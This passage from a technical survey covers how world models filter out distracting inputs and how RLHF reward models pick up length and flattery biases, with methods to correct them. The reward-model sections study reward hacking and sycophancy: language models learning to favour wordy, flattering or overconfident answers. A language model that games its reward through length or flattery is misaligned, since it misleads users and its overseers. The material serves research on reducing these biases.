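| Novelty of the cell's position | 2.22 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true irreducible error | 1.74 |

The two novelty rewards use random network distillation, which measures how poorly a trained network matches the output of a fixed random network on a given input. Every random pattern is new, so an agent that seeks new patterns also ends up among the random cells.

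Guessing 0.5 for every pixel would give an error of 7.07 on the learnable cells too, so the agent with the plain prediction-error reward had learned nothing about them. Curiosity-Critic's estimate for the random cells was within 5 percent of 7.07 after 400 steps. Its agent spent 71 percent of the last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43 percent for a random walk.

The improvement over a random walk is modest, partly because the grid has no obstacles and random movement covers it well. Bhaskara and Wang did not compare their method with ensembles, which measure uncertainty by the disagreement among several world models, and they have not yet tested it on video. The critic also can't distinguish static from something that is learnable in principle but too hard for this network, so the agent would stop seeking out both.

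### What a loss on pixels rewards

Curiosity-Critic changes where an agent goes, but a robot often cannot move away from a distraction. Moving trees, for example, may be in the same picture as the object it has to grasp, so the encoder has to leave them out of its representation. Many world models instead learn by reconstruction, in which a decoder turns the encoder's short representation of a frame back into the pixels of that frame or the next one. The loss adds up the squared errors over all pixels, so an error in a background pixel counts as much as an equal error in a pixel of the object.

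Suppose the representation can store only one number, and the frame contains two independent quantities. An object's position contributes a variance of 1 to the pixels, and the state of a flickering screen contributes 64. Storing the position leaves an error of 64, while storing the screen's state leaves an error of 1, so a model trained to minimize reconstruction error stores the screen's state. With a linear encoder and decoder, this amounts to principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance.

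Predicting the pixels of the next frame changes the ranking of quantities, because a quantity now helps only if its present value carries information about its next one. Keeping a quantity with variance v and correlation ρ between successive frames lowers the error by ρ²v. Pure static has ρ = 0, so keeping it doesn't lower the error, but a large background that moves somewhat predictably can still be kept in place of a small object.

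### Predicting the next representation

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, has no decoder. Its encoder E turns both frames into representations, and a predictor F guesses the second from the first and the action a:

loss = ‖F(E(xₜ), aₜ) − E(xₜ₊₁)‖²

The target is fixed in pixel prediction, but when the encoder also produces the target, it can lower the loss by leaving out whatever is unpredictable.

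The same freedom allows collapse, where the encoder outputs the same constant for every frame and the loss is zero. InfoNCE prevents this with its negatives, and other methods constrain the representations in a batch. VICReg adds a penalty of max(0, γ − standard deviation) for each entry of the representation, which is positive when the entry varies less than a chosen amount γ. It also penalizes covariances between entries, so that they don't all encode the same information. SIGReg, a newer method, pushes the whole distribution of representations toward a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction. A third approach computes the targets with a slowly updated copy of the encoder and doesn't pass gradients through that copy.

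Once every entry has a fixed variance, the number of pixels a quantity affects no longer matters. An entry with variance 1 has a prediction error of 1 − ρ², so the encoder does best by keeping the quantities with the highest ρ². In the linear case this is canonical correlation analysis, which here finds the combinations of present variables and of future variables that correlate most strongly with each other. The table compares the three objectives using invented numbers. A higher value means the objective gives more reason to keep that part of the scene.

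| Part of the scene | v | ρ | Reconstruction (v) | Next pixels (ρ²v) | Next representation (ρ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Random screen | 64 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Swaying trees | 36 | 0.5 | 36 | 9 | 0.25 |
| Still background, different in each video | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

If the representation can hold only one number, a model trained to reconstruct its input encodes the screen, a model trained to predict pixels encodes the trees, and a JEPA encodes the still background. If all the videos had the same background, its variance would be zero and the JEPA would encode the object instead.

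### When reconstruction is the better choice

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact comparison of the two methods for linear models of still images. The joint-embedding model matches the representations of two augmented views of an image, and the reconstruction model recovers the original image from one augmented view. Augmentation therefore plays the role that the passage of time plays in a world model.

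A special case of their result shows where the two methods part. Let the useful part of the image have variance 1 and the irrelevant part variance λ. The augmentation adds noise of variance 1 to the useful part and of variance α²λ to the irrelevant part, so α measures how strongly it disturbs what the model should ignore. Joint embedding ranks each part by the correlation between its two views, which is 1/2 for the useful part and 1/(1 + α²) for the irrelevant one. It keeps the useful part if

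α² > 1

however large λ is. Reconstruction also takes size into account, and its condition is

α² > 2λ − 1

With λ = 0.25, reconstruction succeeds without disturbing the irrelevant part. With λ = 100, it succeeds only if α² exceeds 199. Reconstruction and joint embedding have the same condition at λ = 1, where both parts of the image are equally strong. So reconstruction is better when irrelevant features are weak, and joint embedding is better when they are strong. More data cannot make up for an unsuitable augmentation in either method, whereas a supervised model with enough labeled examples learns to ignore the irrelevant part under any augmentation.

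People rarely know how strong the irrelevant features in their data are, and Van Assel and colleagues consider joint embedding the safer choice for most real data. They tested deep networks on photographs with increasing amounts of pixelation, noise or blur. From the mildest to the most severe level, accuracy fell by an average of 25 percent for MAE, which reconstructs hidden patches of an image. It fell by 10.5 percent for DINO and 12.4 percent for BYOL, which are joint-embedding methods. The methods also use different augmentations, so the training objective may not explain the whole gap.

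Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, ran a similar comparison on a linear dynamical system. Each observation has 20 numbers, which mix a 4-number signal with a nuisance. The signal rotates almost without noise, while the nuisance keeps 90 percent of its previous value at each step and adds random noise. Each model represented its input with 4 numbers. The table gives the test R² of a linear readout that recovers the signal and the nuisance from each model, when the nuisance was at its strongest.

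| Model | Signal | Nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the current observation | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Prediction of the next observation | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| JEPA | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| VJEPA, which predicts a distribution | 0.87 | 0.25 |

Without the nuisance, both models that predict or reconstruct observations recovered the signal almost perfectly. The JEPA scores may be unreliable, because Huang reports exactly the same signal scores with no nuisance and with the strongest nuisance, and a higher score in between. VJEPA and another variant also did much better than the first two models, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the JEPA scores. Huang describes the nuisance as having up to 64 times the signal's variance, but the reported signal-to-noise ratio of −2.2 decibels corresponds to a factor of about 1.7.

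Huang argues that this kind of model will ignore noise whatever its magnitude. That follows from the ranking by ρ² when the signal is easier to predict than the nuisance, as it was in this experiment. The ranking gives the opposite result when the nuisance is easier to predict.

### Backgrounds that are too easy to predict

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) tested that case with 17-frame videos of a single dot moving over a noisy background. The noise either changed every frame or stayed fixed within each video and changed only between videos. After training, the experiment measured how well a linear readout could recover the dot's position from the representation.

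JEPA handled the changing noise well, and unlike reconstruction, it needed no new tuning as the noise grew brighter. It failed with fixed noise, even after separate tuning for each noise level. Reconstruction still worked with fixed noise unless the noise was very bright. A second dot that never moved caused a similar failure in JEPA.

This happens because the model can reach zero loss while ignoring the dot. The encoder copies some of the background noise, and the predictor repeats its input. The background is the same in the next frame, so the prediction is perfect. The noise varies independently from video to video, so VICReg's variance and covariance penalties are also zero. InfoNCE has the same weakness, because the noise identifies the correct video. The paper suggests that a model trained on dashboard-camera footage might likewise encode the slow, predictable clouds and neglect other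 drivers.

Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, found this failure in real robot videos from DROID, a collection of recordings in which people operate a robot arm by remote control. The room, lighting and objects differ from one recording to the next. About 75 percent of the variance in the representations lay between recordings, compared with 28 percent in a simulated task with a fixed camera and background. When trained on prediction alone, the model encoded the room but not the robot. Its plans scored 0 percent on how closely they followed the human operator's path, which is no better than leaving the arm still.

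In simulations with a constant background, the same kind of model could plan. Zhang and colleagues stacked several JEPAs, each predicting twice as far ahead as the one below. One simulated environment contained a distractor that moved smoothly but occasionally jumped to a random place. The lowest level recorded the distractor's position, but the higher levels gradually lost it because a jump was more likely within their longer horizon. All levels kept the agent's position.

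This fits the ranking by ρ². If a nuisance has a correlation of 0.9 over one step and the correlation decays at a constant rate, it falls to 0.43 over eight steps. Predicting further ahead therefore filters out fast-changing nuisances, but not a still background, whose correlation stays at 1 over any number of steps. The filtering also requires parts of the scene to change at different speeds. In simulated manipulation tasks, where the fastest and slowest parts changed at similar rates, the higher levels discarded little.

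### Keeping what the agent controls

A still background contains no information about what the agent did. Inverse dynamics uses this by training a small network I to infer the action from two successive representations, with the added loss

‖I(E(xₜ), E(xₜ₊₁)) − aₜ‖²

If the encoder records only the room, this network cannot infer the agent's action. Adding the term to the prediction loss made planning work on the DROID videos, and a second level improved it further. In the moving-dot experiment, inverse dynamics worked with every kind of noise. But it guarantees only that the encoder records what reveals the agent's own action. When the agent controlled one of three dots, the encoder did not capture the other useful information. For a self-driving car, that information would include the other cars.

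Moving distractors can also make a model's predictions barely depend on the action, even when its representation still contains the action. *Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) added up to 30 moving cells to a grid world and measured the distance between a model's predictions for different actions. The average distance fell from about 1.28 to 0.002, although the training loss kept improving. A separate readout could still recover the action's effect from the representation. In 17 of 36 runs on the Atari game Freeway, the saved version of the model with the lowest validation loss had this fault.

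Their remedy is to subtract the average prediction over all actions. Suppose a model predicts that one entry of the next representation will be 5.2 if the agent moves left, 5.0 if it stays and 4.8 if it moves right. Subtracting the mean of 5.0 leaves +0.2, 0 and −0.2. This removes whatever would have happened under every action, including the movement of the distractors. The method also works on existing models without retraining. It fails when a distractor depends on the action, such as a figure that copies the agent's movements. Li and colleagues constructed such cases and found that the method no longer removed the distractor.

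### Keeping what affects the reward

Bisimulation defines relevance by reward instead of control. Two states are equivalent if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to states that are themselves equivalent. In 2020 Amy Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a training objective for images. It makes the distance between two representations match

d(s₁, s₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ · d(next state after s₁, next state after s₂)

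where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. When the next state is random, the last term compares two distributions. Take two frames that differ only in the clouds. The rewards are equal, and the next frames again differ only in the clouds, so d = γ · d, and the distance must be zero. The other cars on a road, by contrast, stay in the representation if they affect the reward.

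The objective depends on informative rewards. If the training data contain no reward, for example because the agent never reaches its goal, every distance is zero and the encoder may treat all states as the same. A new task with a different reward may also require details that the encoder has discarded. JEPA and inverse dynamics do not need rewards, so they do not tie the representation to one task's reward.

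### Errors that matter for a decision

A world model can also be accurate on average and still lead to bad plans. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured this in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter for the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six describe distractors. Wang and colleagues define the decision-relevant prediction error as the average over predicted steps of

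Σⱼ wⱼ · (predicted value of j − true value of j)²

where the weight wⱼ is zero for every irrelevant number. The total error uses equal weights for all twelve.

One experiment compared 55 world models with the same planner. Forty-eight of them used the true rules of the grid world, with chosen amounts of noise added to the relevant and irrelevant numbers. Two of these 48 had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The one with errors only in the irrelevant numbers reached the goal in 97 percent of trials, while the one with most of its error in the relevant numbers reached it in 37 percent. Across all 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error.

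The correlation is strong partly because the planner reads only the six relevant numbers, so errors in the others cannot affect its choices. Relevance also changes with the task. In a second task, a previously irrelevant color determined which of two places was the goal and which was a hazard. The success rate of a model with a noisy color reading fell from 97 to 82 percent, without any change to the model.

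The other seven models were trained networks, and neither measure reliably ranked them against each other. The table shows four of them, which were trained on the same amount of data but with different weights in the loss.

| Emphasis in the training loss | Success | Total error | Decision-relevant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve numbers equally | 75% | 0.145 | 0.076 |
| Picking up the key and opening the door | 79% | 0.128 | 0.043 |
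| More weight on the relevant numbers | 35% | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Relevant numbers only | 4% | 0.102 | 0.011 |

The model with the lowest error on both measures almost never reached the goal. Wang and colleagues explain that, without training on the distractors, its multi-step predictions drifted away from the kind of states it was trained on. Training a model to ignore irrelevant inputs can therefore do harm if it still receives them.

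Averages also hide errors on rare events. A model trained on random movements had few examples of the agent picking up the key, and it predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key" at the moment of pickup, when the true value was 1. The planner therefore computed that the door would stay shut, and the agent never reached the goal. An attempt to estimate the relevance weights from data failed, so the measure currently requires someone who knows which parts of the state matter.

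### Predicting what another action would have changed

After the fact, an agent knows things that it could not have predicted. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, use this in counterfactual world models, which take an observed outcome and predict how it would have differed under another action with the same luck. They write the next state as

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ, uₜ)

where u stands for all the randomness in the environment. An ordinary world model has to learn how u is distributed. A counterfactual model can infer u, or part of it, from what happened.

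In the simplest experiment, the outcome is the agent's action plus a random number. If the action was 3 and the outcome 7.5, the random number was 4.5, and an action of 5 would have led to 9.5. This calculation doesn't require knowing how large the random number usually is. As the noise increased, the counterfactual model became easier to learn than the ordinary one. Kim and colleagues also prove that the counterfactual model needs less data in the worst case if the randomness is complicated enough or has a much larger effect than the action.

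Actions are also easier to compare when they share the same luck. If luck adds a variance of 100 to an agent's total reward, the difference in reward between two independently simulated futures has a variance of 200 from luck alone. That variance disappears when both futures share the same luck, provided the luck simply adds to the reward. Kim and colleagues' training method therefore compares each real sequence of actions with several counterfactual versions of it. The advantage shrinks if the best action depends heavily on the luck.

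Learning such a model directly requires pairs of outcomes with the same randomness, which usually only a simulator can provide. When such pairs are unavailable, Kim and colleagues use a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise from a random starting pattern. They train it as an ordinary world model, find the starting pattern that reproduces the observed frame, and generate the frame again from that pattern with a different action.

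They tested this on the dinosaur game in the Chrome browser, where a running dinosaur must jump over cacti and avoid birds that appear at random. The counterfactual model kept the obstacles that had actually appeared and changed the dinosaur's movement. Averaged over 15 runs, agents trained with it hit 3.8 percent of obstacles, compared with 7.9 percent for agents trained with the ordinary model. The ordinary model's results had a standard deviation of 14 points, so a few failed runs probably account for much of the gap.

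A counterfactual model can make learning from past experience more efficient, provided the agent's observations reveal enough about the chance events that affected the outcome. It cannot replace an ordinary model for planning, because it needs the actual outcome as an input.

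## Models of human preference that favor long answers

No formula measures how good a language model's answer is, so developers train a second model to score answers. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number r. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Like any predictor, it uses whatever helps it fit the data, including the length of the answer.

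Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of comparisons:

P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). The loss for one comparison is −ln σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other). Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes nothing.

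Suppose every 100 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) add 1 to the score. If two equally good answers differ by 100 tokens, the model gives the longer one a 73 percent chance of being preferred, since σ(1) = 0.73. If they differ by 300 tokens, the chance is 95 percent.

The next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the language model to write answers with high scores, which can turn a moderate length bias in the reward model into a strong one in the language model. A penalty with weight β keeps the language model close to its starting behavior. The optimal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), up to a constant, where r is the answer's score. If 100 extra tokens add 1 to the score and β = 0.5, the longer answer becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to an equally good shorter one.

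In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured such biases with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions had been rewritten. The tested models preferred the wordier version 60.1 percent of the time. Across five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), their choices differed from the majority choice of three human judges in 39.4 percent of cases. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices but at −0.12 with people's choices.

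Language models acting as judges chose the flattering version in about 75 to 85 percent of cases, while people chose it in about 50 percent. The reward models favored flattery about as often as people did. A reward model that matches people in this way may predict their choices well, but its developers may still want it to ignore flattery.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues define what it means to ignore a nuisance Z. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance requires a predictor f to give the same output for every such version of the input:

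f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

A length-invariant reward model would give the same score to two answers that differ only in length. This definition doesn't require several environments, as IRM does, but someone has to specify the nuisance variable, in this case length.

Ordinary data contain only one version of each answer, so nobody can use them to check the definition. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that can be tested on such data. Let K be the part of the input that Z does not affect. An invariant predictor can depend only on K, so its predictions must be independent of Z whenever K is. The causal graph shows when K and Z are independent.

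| Causal structure | Path between K and Z | What an invariant predictor must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome causes the input | K ← Y ↔ Z | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |
| The input causes the outcome, and U is a common cause | K → Y ← U → Z | f(X) is independent of Z |
| The input causes the outcome, and the data are selected | K → Y → S ← Z, with only S = 1 in the data | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |

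In the first row, the double arrow stands for a common cause or selection. K and Z are connected only through Y, so once Y is known, Z adds no information about K. In the second row, Y is a collider, and a path through a collider creates no correlation unless the analysis holds the collider fixed. In the third row, the collider is S, which the dataset holds fixed. This makes K and Z dependent, but also fixing Y blocks the path. The third condition also requires that Y and Z have no common cause, and that the rest of the input adds nothing about Y once K and Z are known.

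When the outcome causes the input, requiring plain independence between a model's predictions and a spurious factor can rule out even a perfect model. For example, if hospitals have different disease rates, a model that diagnoses every X-ray correctly will predict disease more often at some hospitals than at others, so its predictions are not independent of the hospital.

The opposite mistake is possible when the input causes the outcome. Suppose readers vote a review helpful if it is clear or about a book. Half of all reviews are clear, book reviews are always positive, and other reviews are always negative. A model that uses only clarity is invariant to tone. But among the helpful reviews, half of the positive ones and all of the negative ones are clear, so the "given Y" condition would rule this model out.

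Both conditions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient. For example, a reward model could add 1 to the scores of long history answers and short mathematics answers, and subtract 1 from the scores of short history answers and long mathematics answers. If half the prompts are on each subject, long and short answers have the same distribution of scores overall, but changing any answer from long to short, or from short to long, changes its score by 2.

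### The MMD penalty

To enforce independence during training, Veitch and colleagues penalize the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the predictions in different groups. MMD considers a large class of smooth functions, compares each function's average in the two groups, and takes the largest difference. In practice, nobody has to search through the functions, because the squared MMD has a simple formula:

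MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 · E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are random predictions from the first group, b and b′ are random predictions from the second, and k measures similarity. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2). If every long answer scores 1 and every short one scores 0, the first two terms are each 1, the last is 2 × 0.61, and MMD² is 0.79. If the gap is 0.1 instead of 1, MMD² is 0.01. With this k, MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are identical, whereas CORAL compares only covariances.

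Training adds λ times the MMD to the usual loss. For plain independence, the penalty compares all cases with Z = 0 to all cases with Z = 1. For independence given the label, it compares the two groups separately within each label and adds the results.

Veitch and colleagues trained the language model BERT to predict star ratings from reviews in which altered spellings of "the" and "and" indicated Z, then swapped the spellings. The swap changed as few as 1.4 percent of the predicted labels with the conditional penalty, which fits this case because the rating causes the text, and as few as 2.8 percent with the plain penalty. In another test where the label caused the text, the plain penalty made predictions more sensitive to the nuisance than no penalty did. On MultiNLI, only the conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy.

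They also prove a guarantee for new data in which only the common cause or the selection rule changes, while the causal structure and the proportions of the labels stay the same. On such data, the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss also has the lowest loss of all invariant predictors. When the input causes the outcome, the guarantee needs further assumptions, for example that a common cause adds to the effect of K without interacting with it.

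### A reward model with the penalty

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied this idea to reward models. In their causal graph, the answer influences the person's choice, and length also influences it directly because people are biased. This is the causal direction without selection, so they use the plain condition. They sort answers into bins by length and minimize

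−Σ ln σ(score of preferred − score of rejected) + λ · Σ MMD(scores in one bin, scores in another)

where the second sum covers all pairs of bins. They also tested a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to the preferred and the rejected answers.

The flattery experiment used prompts in which a user suggests an answer but expresses doubt. The phrase "Yes, you are right." came before the preferred answer in 80 percent of the pairs and before the rejected one in the other 20 percent. Each reward model trained on these pairs was then used to train a language model based on Llama-3 8B. The table gives the share of test prompts for which all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase.

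| Reward model | Phrase in all 50 answers |
|---|---|
| Standard | 92.67% |
| Plain penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The conditional penalty did better, although the plain one is the right choice under the causal graph. This may be because the researchers placed the phrase according to which answer was preferred, which made it an effect of the label in this experiment. Of the answers that contain the phrase, 80 percent are the preferred ones, so even a score based only on correctness would be higher for them on average. The plain penalty would penalize such a score, while the conditional penalty would not.

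The test is also narrower than the word "flattery" implies, because the user's suggestion was correct in every prompt and the phrase was therefore true. The experiment shows that the penalty can weaken a stock phrase, but not that it stops a model from endorsing false beliefs.

For a test on film reviews, Wang and colleagues selected training data in which every positive review concerned one topic, such as music. The conditional version reduced the bias toward that topic more than the plain version did, but its accuracy on reviews without the topic averaged 61 percent, compared with 74 percent for the standard reward model and 88 percent for the plain version. On restaurant reviews, the conditional version reduced the bias and was at least 97 percent accurate for every topic.

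The length experiments used the Alpaca dataset of instructions and answers. Language models trained with either version of the penalty generally won more comparisons than models trained with a standard reward model and a simple deduction for length. When the reward models ranked 50 answers to each prompt, a larger λ moved shorter answers toward the top. This shows a weaker preference for long answers, but it could result from either a score that is invariant to length or a bias toward short answers.

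### Is the error irreducible?

Wang and colleagues propose a method to reduce the effect of spurious correlations, which they attribute to "irreducible error". But a spurious feature cannot be a source of irreducible error in the usual sense, because it lowers the best possible predictor's error on the training distribution.

Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time. With unlimited data, a flexible reward model would learn a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, because that difference best predicts their choices. It is an error only if equally good answers should have equal scores. More comparisons by the same people would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise. In the earlier decomposition, this is the error from a shift, the gap between the average outcome in training and the one that matters in use.

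The practical part of the remark is therefore correct, since more data of the same kind does not help. But comparisons by less biased people would reduce the error, and a different training objective might too.

### Separating causal and non-causal features

The MMD penalty works only on a nuisance that someone has named and measured. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tried to remove this requirement. Their model, CausalRM, turns the language model's representation of a prompt and answer into two shorter lists, one of 128 numbers for causal features and one of 512 for everything else. Training has four parts:

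1. A reward head predicts people's choices from the causal list alone.
2. A decoder reconstructs the original representation from both lists, so that together they retain most of its information.
3. A second head predicts people's choices from the non-causal list. Its gradient reaches the encoder with the sign reversed, as in DANN, which removes information about the choices from that list.
4. A penalty limits the amount of information in each list.

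To test the influence of length, Yang and colleagues sorted correct solutions to mathematics problems into bins by length and computed the average normalized score in each bin. The table shows the standard deviation of these averages and the share of pairs in which the model scored the better answer higher. ODIN is a 2024 method that gives a reward model separate outputs for quality and length.

| Reward model | Score variation across length bins | Accuracy, familiar datasets | Accuracy, new datasets |
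|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.12 | 68.8% | 83.2% |
| MMD penalty on length | 0.09 | 69.3% | 83.6% |
| CausalRM | 0.03 | 70.1% | 85.6% |

A standard reward model had accuracies of 67.9 and 83.0 percent. In this test the baseline reward models gave long solutions lower scores, so the result concerns a bias against length. Low variation is also weak evidence by itself, because a model that gave every answer the same score would have zero variation. Yang and colleagues therefore took correct solutions and made only the final result wrong. CausalRM's score fell in 86.1 percent of cases, and the standard model's fell in 65.0 percent.

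In another test, 80 percent of the preferred answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones in a set of dialogues began with the phrase "Sure, here is the response:". On test dialogues where the phrase no longer predicted which answer was preferred, CausalRM was 70.6 percent accurate, compared with 67.1 percent for the MMD penalty and 59.2 percent for the standard model.

It is less clear why CausalRM works. The reversed gradient removes from the non-causal list anything that helps predict people's choices, but spurious features also help predict those choices in the training data. If people favor long answers, this part of the objective pushes length out of the non-causal list, and the decoder then makes it more likely that length is stored in the causal one. Yang and colleagues prove that the method can identify the causal features, but the proof assumes that the data come from several environments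 and that the causal list has the same distribution in all of them. No term in the training objective enforces the second assumption. The limits on information seem to account for much of the method's accuracy, which fell from 70.6 to 46.0 percent in the phrase test without them.

### Training on altered answers

Another approach is to create the missing counterfactual answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature is marked as worse, and disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The method requires a list of unwanted features. Because it marks the wordier answer as worse rather than equal, it could also train the model to penalize length.

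Rewriting only the nuisance is also difficult. Shortening an answer may remove a necessary step, and a paraphrase may introduce a mistake. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid this by rewriting the quality of an answer and leaving the nuisances unnamed. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

1. A language model lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
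2. It rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one attribute. Each original and its rewrite form a new training pair with a known winner.
3. Some of the pairs, old and new, are attached to an unrelated question and labeled as ties.

The ties matter because a clearer answer is often longer too, so the pairs from step 2 could teach the model to reward length. Under an unrelated question, both answers are useless and only their superficial differences remain. With d as the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

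−½ · [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)]

This is lowest at d = 0, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 0.81 at d = 1.

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models based on Gemma-2-9B and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Accuracy rose from 79.1 percent with standard Bradley-Terry training to 85.5 percent with Crome. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, reached 83.5 percent. Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from safety questions, and Crome was 3.3 points worse on a set of difficult chat questions. Another benchmark, reWordBench, alters the text in ways that preserve its meaning, such as by paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant code. A type of model that compares two answers directly improved from 60.0 to 67.9 percent on this benchmark, even with a smaller open model as the rewriter. Every version with ties was more robust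 than the version with quality rewrites alone.

Crome does not need a list of spurious attributes, but it depends on how a language model judges quality. If that model favors thoroughness in every answer, its "improved" answers will have the same bias. The pairs labeled as ties reduce this bias only to the extent that the reward model treats an answer's length the same way under related and unrelated questions.

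### A useful rule that is not invariant

Enforcing an invariance perfectly can still discard useful information. In a counterexample by Veitch and colleagues, the label Y and the nuisance Z are each 0 or 1, and the only input is X = Y AND Z. For example, Y could be whether a student knows a proof, and Z whether the page has room for it. The examiner sees only X, whether the page contains a complete proof.

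For a student who knows the proof, taking away the space changes X from 1 to 0. An invariant predictor must therefore give the same prediction for both values of X. If half the students know the proof, the best such prediction is a probability of 0.5, which has a cross-entropy loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

Consider a rule that predicts "knows the proof" with certainty when X = 1 and gives a probability of 0.5 when X = 0. When X = 1, it is always right and has no loss. When X = 0, its loss is 0.69, the same as the constant's. No change in the relation between Y and Z can make this rule worse than the constant, and it is better wherever any complete proofs appear. If half the pages have room, independently of what the students know, its average loss is 0.75 × 0.69 = 0.52.

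The conditional penalty would discourage this rule because, for students who know the proof, the rule's prediction depends on the space. An invariant predictor cannot use any evidence that the nuisance affects, even if that evidence is reliable everywhere. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor also has the lowest worst-case loss if three conditions hold: such evidence adds no information about Y once K and Z are known, each value of Z occurs with more than one label, and the guarantee on new data holds.

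### When length is part of quality

An answer often needs a certain length to be complete. A list of a drug's dangerous interactions has to be long enough to include them all, and a person who prefers the complete list is not showing a length bias. The right length also depends on the prompt. If a dataset contains both an essay question and a request for a single date, equalizing scores across length bins compares answers to different prompts, which nobody would choose between.

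In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) use a narrower standard: wordiness alone should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. For school mathematics problems, they compared wrong answers averaging 184 words with concise (171-word) and wordy (477-word) versions of correct answers. Of five reward models, an older one based on DeBERTa favored the wordy versions. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias, choosing the wrong answer more often when the correct one was wordy.

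One remedy finds the direction in the model's representation that separates wordy correct answers from concise ones, then subtracts each answer's component along it. This reduced the bias in both directions without lowering accuracy on the concise answers. The same method did not work for flattery, which suggests that no single direction represents it.

A length correction can also look successful only because the results are pooled across prompts. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a published method that adjusts scores for length after training. On one set of prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, all four of the newer reward models favored shorter answers after the correction, three of them with a stronger correlation than before. On mathematics problems,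 all five models favored longer answers after the correction. RLHF depends on comparing answers to the same prompt, so the pooled correlation is the wrong measure of whether the correction worked.

Penalizing length can also strengthen a model's bias toward sounding certain. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with RLHF and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. At the largest deduction, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens on average. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-answer factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Lamparth and colleagues explain that expressions of doubt take up space and that reward models already score them lower, so a length penalty encourages the model to sound certain. Accuracy may also have fallen because the model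 lost words that helped it reach the right answer, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

Length is also connected to flattery. Eight language models wrote 14,375 answers to people who described a personal conflict and whom other readers had judged to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, apparently because telling people they were wrong takes more explanation. A penalty on length could therefore favor flattery, although Lamparth and colleagues found no significant increase in flattery in their own training runs.

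## Fine-tuning on restaurant reviews in which the shortcut always holds

Reweighting needs at least a few training examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied a dataset that has none. They took restaurant reviews rated from 0 to 4 and kept those that mention the restaurant's ambiance only if the rating was 3 or 4, and the others only if it was 0, 1 or 2. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, an already trained language model, on these reviews. Each prompt contained a review and a list of the topics it mentions, such as food or ambiance, and the model learned to answer with the rating.

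The cue is right in every example, so neither reweighting nor comparing environments can help. The rules "high if the review mentions ambiance" and "high if the review is favorable" both fit all the training data, so the reason to prefer the second has to come from outside it. Here that reason comes from the researchers, who know which cue is misleading, and from Llama's earlier training, where it learned what a favorable review looks like.

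### Asking for the shortcut during training

Inoculation prompting puts the researchers' knowledge into the training prompts:

1. Add an instruction to every training prompt that asks for the unwanted behavior or describes the shortcut. One example is "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."
2. Fine-tune the model on the original answers.
3. Leave the instruction out when using the model.

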